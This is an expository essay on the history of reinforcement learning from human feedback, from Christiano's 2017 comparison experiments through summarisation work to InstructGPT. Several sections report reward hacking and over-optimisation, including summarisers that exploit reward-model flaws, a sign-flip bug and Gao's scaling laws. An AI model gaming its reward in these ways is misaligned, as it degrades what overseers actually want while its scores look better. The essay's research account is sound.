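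The sceptics' objection was about arithmetic, and the 2017 paper has the numbers to answer it. Its Atari agents trained for 50 million time steps. The game runs at 15 steps per second, so this is

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{15 \times 3600} \approx 926 \text{ hours}$$

of play. Someone who watched all of it for forty hours a week would need 23 weeks per game. Instead, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each 25 steps long, and so judged

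$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

of what the agent did, or about five hours of footage. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons take roughly five hours of work, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage. They put the computing at about $25, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

| | Judging all the play | Judging selected clips |
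|---|---|---|
| Footage judged | 926 hours | 5 hours |
| Labour at the same wage | about $6,700 | about $36 |
| Computing | about $25 | about $25 |

If people had to judge everything, labour would cost nearly 270 times as much as computing, and researchers would have strong reason to look for a method that didn't need them. With labour at $36 and computing at about $25, the two costs are similar. Halving the number of comparisons would save only about $18 of the $61 total, which is why Christiano and colleagues say that further savings in feedback already bring diminishing returns.

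The $36 labor estimate excludes the researchers' salaries, the failed runs, the software for showing clips to contractors, and the work of writing the instructions. It also assumes that judges can be hired at minimum wage, which is reasonable for Pong but not for medicine or tax law. The agent's 926 hours of experience cost only $25 because they took place in a simulator. A physical robot would have needed 926 hours of real time.

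With an afternoon of judging, people could teach a toy car to climb a hill in 2012 and, thanks to deep networks and newer reinforcement learning algorithms, an agent to play an Atari game by 2017. Human feedback itself had not become cheaper. Wages didn't fall, and the earlier systems had often needed less labour than the new one. APRIL, the 2012 method that learned from rankings, needed about 15 answers. Christiano and colleagues say that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that line of work, although the short clips kept the human time to less than ten times as much.

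### Why not learn from demonstrations?

In 2017, learning from demonstrations was a serious alternative to learning from comparisons. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from a person's demonstrations, dates from the late 1990s, and researchers had recently scaled it up to deep networks. *Imitation learning* is simpler because the agent just copies the demonstrations.

Both methods need someone who can demonstrate the task, so researchers couldn't use them to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Leike and his co-authors note that demonstrations usually have to come from experts, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. Even a perfect imitator can improve on the person it copies only by being faster and steadier. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano similarly objected that a question-answering system trained to match human answers gets no credit for a good answer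 that a person wouldn't have given. It also doesn't learn to admit ignorance about something that every human knows.

Inverse reinforcement learning offered a way to outperform the demonstrator, because an agent that knew what someone was trying to do could do it better. But many rewards fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, since it makes every behaviour equally good. The method also infers goals indirectly. Leike and his co-authors point out that telling a machine you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making your own coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

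The deeper difficulty is that people make mistakes. Suppose a woman loses a game of chess to her young nephew. She may have wanted to win and played badly, or she may have wanted him to win and played well. The moves are the same in both cases, so an algorithm given only the moves needs an assumption about how good she is at getting what she wants. Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* supposes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation, and asks for any reasonable account of what the person wants. Even without these practical obstacles, he thought the problem was wide open.

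More accurate prediction doesn't solve this, because a perfect model of the woman would lose to the nephew in exactly the same way. To improve on her, the machine has to identify which parts of her behaviour are errors, and researchers' models of error were very crude. One, for example, assumed that people choose well but with some random noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) later formalized this worry. It showed that observing an agent of unknown rationality in more and more environments can't reveal its reward, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't fix the problem. The result came too late to influence the 2017 experiments, but Christiano already had the informal argument.

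Comparisons are still subject to human error, but Christiano explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that they need a much simpler assumption, which is that the person can tell which of two attempts is better. He was interested in the technique because he saw it as the most basic thing one could do and because it made its assumption clear. He didn't think it was the best possible approach, but he suspected that improvements would mostly save human time.

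Comparisons stop working when that assumption fails. In the interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that drafts an infrastructure bill. Few people could look at two bills and say which would turn out better. He considered such cases more interesting for long-term safety than those where people can already judge. Inferring goals from everything people write and do might help with them in principle, but he knew of no credible proposal for making that work.

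Researchers kept using demonstrations after they took up comparisons. By the end of 2018 they had combined the two in Atari games, and the supervised fine-tuning of today's assistants is a form of imitation. They rejected demonstrations mainly as a way to train a machine to outperform its teachers.

### Why not write the theory first?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published in 2016, addressed another weakness of learning from demonstrations, which is that it overlooks how a person who knows a machine is watching can act in order to teach it. The paper defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. Both do best when the robot tries to learn the reward and the human helps it.

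Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as a special case of this game, in which the human can only state preferences between clips. The game gives a robot reason to treat human behaviour as information about its goal, but somebody still has to specify beforehand which rewards the robot considers possible and how likely each one is. Leike and his co-authors object that this replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior over rewards. They also doubt that anyone could use an optimal solution, since it would prescribe how the human has to behave. And if people could observe their own reward function, as the game assumes, they could enter it directly and would not need the game.

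Other theoretical work was further from anything a laboratory could run. MIRI's technical agenda included questions about how an ideal agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about, and what agents could do with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever finish. Leike and his co-authors grant that such research had made some progress, but say that even complete answers would leave a gap between the mathematics and a working system, and that the results so far were better read as aids to intuition. They were arguing for a rival programme, so their verdict isn't neutral. But anyone with a simulator and a few contractors could test a reward model within a week and learn from how it failed, which wasn't possible with a definition of human values that nobody can compute.

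### Judging is easier than doing

The 2018 research programme makes two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn its users' intentions accurately enough. Leike and his co-authors reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks can learn other concepts that nobody can define if they have enough labelled examples.

In a 2018 follow-up to the comparison paper, Ibarz and colleagues checked learned rewards against the true score in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in some games, including BeamRider, and poorly in others, including Breakout. The researchers also froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. Leike and his co-authors thought that a better reward model would solve this problem in principle, but they said that whether it could be solved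 in practice was possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

Their second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They use an analogy from computer science. Known algorithms can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits each of many cities exactly once using only existing roads, but checking a proposed trip only requires looking up each road on it.

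The assumption favours comparisons over demonstrations and explains why comparisons can take little effort, but it has clear exceptions. If a system answers a hard question with "yes", a judge has to work out the answer to know whether it is right, so judging is no easier than answering. Asking for an explanation may help, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to find. But some outcomes are hard to judge however much the system explains. Leike and his co-authors mention machine code, which few people can read, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to appear.

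*Recursive reward modeling* is a proposal for training AI on tasks that people struggle to evaluate unaided. If someone wanted an AI to write a fantasy novel, comparing whole novels would take them days per judgment. So they first use ordinary comparisons to train simpler assistants that summarise a plot, check the grammar or describe how a character develops. With this help, they can judge novels much faster, and their judgments train the novel-writing AI. That AI might then help to evaluate something harder still. An open question is whether errors build up, with small errors in an assistant leading to larger ones in the AI it helps to train.

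This is a version of Christiano's *iterated amplification*, the plan in the January 2017 slides, in which a person working with copies of the current AI oversees the next one. Another extension is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two copies of a system argue about a question in short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The hope is that lying is harder than telling the truth when an equally able opponent can expose the lie. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify an image from a few pixels, and it did better when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Leike and his co-authors asked whether this would carry over to claims that are hard to check, and whether people could still judge well if the debaters were more persuasive than people are.

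Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate all require a system to learn from judgments that are expensive to collect. Christiano therefore thought the plain method had to come first. Until someone could train an agent on a practical number of human judgments, nobody could build the more elaborate schemes or find out which of the feared problems were real. The value of these schemes remains uncertain. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still argued that evaluation is easier than generation, including for alignment research, but he said of the proposed supervision methods that "we don't really know how well they work".

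### Why 2017 and not 2009?

The safety worry long predated the experiments. Leike and his co-authors trace it through Isaac Asimov's robot stories and the mathematician Norbert Wiener to Bostrom in 2003 and Yudkowsky in 2004. Yudkowsky's essays on complexity and fragility had been public for about eight to ten years by the time of the experiments. This suggests that the argument alone wasn't enough, since somebody could have tried to act on it in 2009, when TAMER was already learning Tetris from a trainer's key presses.

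Researchers' motives changed as learning from comparisons became more tractable. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. By 2017 both OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, whose members ran the comparison experiments together. People who took AI safety seriously now had access to the best reinforcement learning code and the machines to run it on. The algorithms became good enough in the same two or three years, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of safety concerns from that of better algorithms.

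In January 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues published another method for training agents with live human feedback, and *Deep TAMER* followed in September. Both grew out of research on letting people teach agents and robots, with no obvious influence from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. If a technical barrier had just fallen, one would expect several groups to move at once. But neither group did quite what the OpenAI and DeepMind team did. Christiano and colleagues note that MacGlashan's agents learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which would be unworkable for a game that takes thousands of hours to learn. The team that went furthest in reducing the human time needed was the one that thought the safety of future systems might depend on doing so.

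For this team, cost was part of the safety problem, so it helps explain why they wanted to use comparisons as well as when they took them up. Cost alone wouldn't explain their interest, because a cheaper method appeals only to people who want what it produces. But Leike and his co-authors list being economical as one of three requirements for any alignment method, because developers will be tempted to build unaligned systems if aligned ones cost more or perform worse. Christiano had made much the same point in *Efficient feedback* about methods that require a lot of interaction. They wanted feedback to be cheap so that competitors would have no reason to do without it, whereas a roboticist would want cheap feedback to save money.

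Someone would probably have scaled up human feedback even without the safety motive. Christiano has said that it was going to happen sooner or later, and engineers who needed a reward for a dialogue system were already asking for it in 2016. The safety motive may have brought the work forward by only a year or two. It had more influence on the direction of later work, because a team that hoped to build amplification and debate needed systems that could discuss their answers with people. The running example in *Efficient feedback* had been a program that answers questions in ordinary language.

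## Scale: why the method moved to language models

Christiano tried to move from games to language almost at once. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who went on to build OpenAI's first GPT model, helped him build a prototype that applied human feedback to LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. The results weren't promising enough to justify a bigger version. Christiano had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but he later judged both plans too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to build debate on top of human feedback, started a larger team in 2018. The team published its first results in September 2019, in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues.

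The method changed little in those two years. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text much as Christiano and colleagues had applied it to robots, but they started from a pretrained language model and penalized the trained model for drifting from it. The team also had to build a lot of software for training large language models, so the weakness of the 2017 models wasn't the only cause of the delay.

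### What text offers

Unlike an Atari game, text seldom comes with a score. Ziegler and colleagues single out dialogue because the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the person taking part.

People can also judge a short text quickly. Ziegler and colleagues showed them a passage from a book with four possible continuations, each at most 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and asked which was best. Offering four continuations instead of two spread the time spent reading the passage over more options. Longer texts take longer to judge. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, report thousands of hours of labour for about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, or roughly two minutes or more per comparison. The contractors who judged robot clips in 2017 had needed three to five seconds per judgment. Judging language therefore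 took more labour than judging robots, so saving labour can't be why researchers moved to language.

The biggest advantage is that a reward model for text learns much of what it needs during pretraining, before it sees any comparisons. An Atari reward model starts with random settings and has to learn from the comparisons what a ball or a car is. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model for text by taking a copy of the language model and adding a new final layer that outputs a single number. A network that is good at predicting the next word of a story has probably already learned to tell a cheerful passage from a grim one. The comparisons then only have to teach it which of the differences it can already detect matter to people.

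### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million *parameters*. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. When the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons per task, judges preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

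The researchers also trained a version whose reward came from an existing classifier, which had learned from Amazon reviews to tell praise from complaint. Judges preferred the version trained on human comparisons in 77% of cases. A happy story evidently differs from a favourable product review, and 5,000 judgments about the actual task worked better than a large set of judgments about a related one.

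The other two tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts. The researchers used 60,000 comparisons, and the models became what they call "smart copiers". The models copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries, and 98% in their news summaries, whole from the original text. The copying was fairly skilful. The Reddit model began 28% of its summaries with the post's first three words, but almost never did so when the post opened with "hi", "hello" or similar padding.

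Copying helps keep summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model, 26 from the model that copied were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers had told judges to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, so the result is partly what they asked for.

That doesn't explain why judges preferred the copier's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, or why they liked the first three sentences of a post even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many judges were mainly checking for copied sentences, since this is a quick way to check accuracy. The reward model had learned the judges' choices well enough, but those choices were a poor measure of a summary's quality. When two researchers picked the best of four summaries, they agreed about 60% of the time,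 whereas a researcher and a hired judge agreed less than half the time.

### The penalty for drifting

Ziegler and colleagues adapted their penalty for drifting from earlier work on dialogue and music. They subtracted it from the reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the model's response, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The model in training would write $y$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the original model with probability $\rho(y\mid x)$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over everything the model in training writes is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

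Stiennon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05. If the original model would write a summary once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model writes it once in 10, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23. If the trained model just as often writes gibberish that the original model would write once in $10^{40}$ attempts, the penalty is 0.05 × log $10^{39}$, or about 4.5. A 4.5-point lead in the reward model's score corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the text by 90 to 1, so training favors gibberish only if the reward model scores it far too high.

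The penalty keeps the model's text close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the model from giving the same answer every time. In the style tasks, the researchers asked judges only about style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the stories coherent and on topic.

It is still a fairly loose constraint. If training could run to perfection, the best policy would be

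$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. With $\beta$ at 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Real training usually stops well short of this. After two million practice texts, Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap between their policies and the best possible one.

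A bug in the researchers' code showed what the penalty contributes. A change to the program reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model wrote fluent English while it was trained to get the lowest score it could. Judges had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

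### Better judges and a better summariser

Stiennon and colleagues set out to fix the copying, and changed how they worked with the judges more than they changed the algorithm. Ziegler's team had collected comparisons continuously while training the model, which made bad judging hard to notice in time. Stiennon's team collected them in large batches and trained the judges first. The researchers answered judges' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the least accurate judges. They also had judges write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, to expose ambiguities. On one set of comparisons, judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

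A GPT-3-style model first learned to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Copies of it then became the starting points for both the reward model and the summariser.

The researchers measured how often judges preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. The rate was 61% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback and 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. The feedback models usually filled most of the 48 tokens they were allowed, and judges tended to prefer longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the feedback models' results by only about five percentage points. The Reddit-trained models also summarised news articles well without having trained on any.

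The comparison is slightly unfair to imitation, because the supervised model learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written, and nobody had paid for those to be good. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries. Their result therefore shows that feedback beats imitating existing text, but doesn't show whether spending the same money on better examples would have worked as well.

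Larger model size probably contributed to the progress since 2019, but its effect can't be separated from that of other changes using these two papers alone. The successful 1.3-billion-parameter model was less than twice as large as the earlier model that copied. Ziegler and colleagues had named data quality as their main limitation, and between the two projects the team improved the judging, started reinforcement learning from a supervised model, and altered parts of the algorithm.

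The 2020 paper offers cleaner evidence. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. If both trends hold, doubling the size improves accuracy about as much as tripling the comparisons. Computing power could therefore partly replace thousands of hours of human judging, but training also required a lot of computing. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser by reinforcement learning took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

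### ROUGE against the learned reward

Stiennon and colleagues also ran the most direct comparison of a hand-coded and a learned reward on a language task, using the word-overlap score ROUGE as the hand-coded reward. They first tested how well each predicted which of two summaries people preferred. ROUGE gave the preferred summary the higher score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from the feedback-trained model. On these harder pairs, the learned reward matched judges' choices 62% of the time, roughly as often as two judges agreed with each other.

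ROUGE was a weak guide to the quality of mediocre summaries and useless for choosing between good ones, which often differ only in emphasis or in whether a detail is right.

The second test was to optimise both rewards. The researchers used *best-of-N sampling* rather than reinforcement learning, which would have been awkward because the scores run on different scales and each might need different settings. The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model writes $N$ summaries of the same post, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so the scale of the score has no effect. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation, and the researchers went up to 2,048. They did this with ROUGE and with three learned reward models, then asked people to compare the selected summaries with the human-written ones.

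Optimizing for either the reward model or ROUGE improved summaries at first, but with ROUGE, human approval peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level, then fell much faster as the researchers optimized further. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of comparing each summary with the human-written one, which the reward model never sees.

The reward models had an advantage, because the people who judged the outcome came from the same pool, and had the same training, as those whose choices the models had learned to predict. ROUGE is also only one formula, though it was the standard one for summarisation. Stiennon and colleagues mention that in 2019, with about 2,500 human ratings of news summaries, Böhm and colleagues had also found that people preferred a system that optimised a learned reward to one that optimised ROUGE.

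Stiennon and colleagues compared a learned reward with a formula on a practical task and showed how much quality the formula lost. For an engineer building a summariser, this was a better argument for learned rewards than anything in the literature on value complexity. The researchers also wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods.

### When more training makes the answers worse

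The learned reward failed in the same way as ROUGE, but only after more optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties. With light training, judges liked the summaries better. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the judges' approval fell, and eventually the predictions were the opposite of what people preferred. This is *over-optimisation*, the form of reward hacking in which further increases in the proxy reduce what it is meant to measure.

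Researchers know some weaknesses in the reward models that a summariser might exploit. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the large reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even in a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice.

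Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes far more human judgments than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

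They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Two short formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty). Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ the formula gives:

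| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, here 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. An engineer who generates 60,000 answers and picks the highest-scoring one uses 400 times as much computing and gets a worse result. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

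Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more, which is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to be better at finding flaws in its reward. Disappointingly, the penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping the training early in their experiments, so it did not improve the true score available at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

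These measurements bear on the older dispute about fragility. Random noise would be a harmless explanation for a disappointing proxy. If the reward model's score were the true score plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread, half of any apparent gain would be real, so the true score should keep rising, only more slowly than predicted. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so simple noise can't be the whole explanation. The reward model's errors must be worse on the outputs that optimisation favours, as the extremal version of Goodhart's law predicts. But the decline was smooth and predictable, and better reward models postponed it, so the reward was far less fragile than one that is 95% right and worth nothing.

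The experiment also leaves out part of the problem, because it measures how far a reward model departs from a gold standard that is itself a reward model of the same family. If the gold model has the same errors as human judges, such as rewarding copied sentences, the gold score will rise as those errors become more common.

Later methods show the same effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality and found the same rise and fall, which Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to quantify how much over-optimisation limits the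 performance training can reach. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help a company decide how many more comparisons to buy.

### Did the wish for feedback drive the scaling?

In Dario Amodei's account, larger language models made human feedback useful, and the wish to use human feedback was also a reason to build larger models. In a recorded conversation among the co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that he and other former OpenAI staff started in 2021, he said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the models of the time weren't smart enough for it.

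He was recalling this years later, among friends, but he had said something similar at the time. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model that people could interact with and give feedback on, strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". According to Hao's book about OpenAI, GPT-1 was too limited for this, so Amodei began working with Radford, and his safety researchers trained the series of larger models that led to GPT-2. The failed prototype of 2017 is consistent with this account, since people who had just watched human feedback fail on a small language model had an obvious reason to want a bigger one.

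"The whole reason" is still too strong, because co-founders gave other reasons in the same conversation. One remembered hoping that language models would guarantee that AI systems picked up people's implicit knowledge, at a time when many expected powerful AI not to understand human values at all. Another said that the safety team studied scaling to forecast AI progress, because good forecasts would make people take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

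Amodei's belief in scaling is also older than RLHF. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he says he became convinced between 2014 and 2017 that larger models could do a very wide range of cognitive tasks. He told Fortune (2023) that the group who left to found Anthropic had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that scaling alone would not be enough. RLHF is a natural candidate for what else was needed, but plenty of people held the first belief without the second.

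Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, have given reasons for scaling models that don't depend on human feedback. In a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario calls scaling a big part of the path to artificial general intelligence. They also describe large models as a laboratory for safety research, since some problems appear only above a certain size. For example, a model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got 70 or 80% of them right. Dario also told a16z, an investment firm, that GPT-3's unexpected ability to write simple Python programs persuaded him that further scaling would make models good at reasoning.

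His claim is plausible for GPT-2, because GPT-1 had seemed too weak for feedback and the team used GPT-2 for feedback as soon as it could. It is much less plausible for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, because Stiennon and colleagues got their main result with a model less than a hundredth of that size. Summarising Reddit posts is very different from a conversation about human values, which might need a far larger model. But according to Hao, Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible to increase OpenAI's lead over its competitors, and other leaders backed him for their own reasons, including the company's public profile.

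By early 2022 Amodei could name large language models from DeepMind and Google, and he thought groups in China, South Korea and Israel had built them too. These groups could copy GPT-3, and they did not need a theory about human feedback to want a model like it. If OpenAI's safety team had not been interested in language, someone else would very likely have scaled language models anyway, perhaps a few years later. It is harder to say who would have trained them on human comparisons. In 2020 most of the people who knew how to do that were the safety researchers who had wanted larger models in the first place, and some had begun to apply the method to the models OpenAI was selling.

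## Commercial pressure: from InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI's only commercial product was an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to GPT-3 and get text back. GPT-3 was awkward to use because, like any model that has only been pretrained, it continued text instead of following instructions. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune newsletter, gives an example from Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team at OpenAI a year earlier. If someone asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with more requests, first to explain climate change to a six-year-old and then to explain the big bang.

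OpenAI's safety researchers set out to fix this. After their work on summaries in 2020, some of Christiano's team started applying the same methods to the company's commercial models. Ryan Lowe came to lead the project, which produced InstructGPT. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes its answer to the Moon request, which begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

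### Three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the procedure. Each stage uses a set of *prompts*, the texts that users send to the model.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their preferences.
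3. The supervised model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher, minus a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Nobody had to judge these answers.

Ranking made better use of the contractors' time than comparing one pair at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These carry less information than the same number of separate judgments because many follow from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could.

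The reward model learned from the rankings with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues had used for robots, except that a whole answer takes the place of a clip. For one prompt $x$, training minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{y_w \succ y_l}\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor ranked higher in each pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts a difference in reward into a probability. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

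OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI to do the writing and ranking. It chose people who did well on a test of spotting harmful answers and being sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, roughly as often as the researchers had agreed about summaries, even though the prompts covered a much wider range of tasks.

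Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the customers had submitted them through the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, to an early version of InstructGPT that OpenAI had deployed in January 2021. These prompts gave OpenAI a large sample of what people actually want from a language model, which most academic researchers lacked. About 57% of the requests called for open-ended writing, which is hard to score by formula.

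### A small model that people preferred

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and this result drew the most attention. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of the 40 people who had produced that data. However, the new group came from the same two suppliers.

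OpenAI describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. It did not give the small model more knowledge than one a hundred times its size. Some of the other improvements were also limited. On tasks where answers should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but only when prompted to be respectful, and it was no less biased. It also followed harmful instructions more closely, so when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

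The training took little compute compared with building GPT-3. The figures below are in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work for a computer that does a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| Training | Computing | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 175 billion parameters | 60 | 1.6% |

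The team concluded from these figures that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the moment, better value than training larger ones. This reasoning did not depend on an interest in safety. However, the table leaves out labour. Leike later guessed, very roughly, that InstructGPT had cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, counting the code, the contractors and the researchers' time.

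### The alignment tax

At first, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 at some standard academic tests, such as translation and answering questions about a passage. Researchers call the performance lost by aligning a system an *alignment tax*. Like Leike and his co-authors in 2018, the team worried that developers would not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

The fix was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During reinforcement learning, the researchers mixed in some of the text from GPT-3's pretraining and rewarded the model for predicting it, so that in effect training maximised

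$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score minus the penalty for drifting, $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, $\pi(z)$ is the probability the model assigns to it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. If the model improves its answers by getting worse at predicting ordinary text, the drop in the second term offsets the gain in the first.

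Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the losses without making contractors like the answers less. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the new model beat GPT-3, though it still lagged on translation and two reading tests. The mixture worked better than a heavier penalty for drifting, probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covers much more of what GPT-3 had learned.

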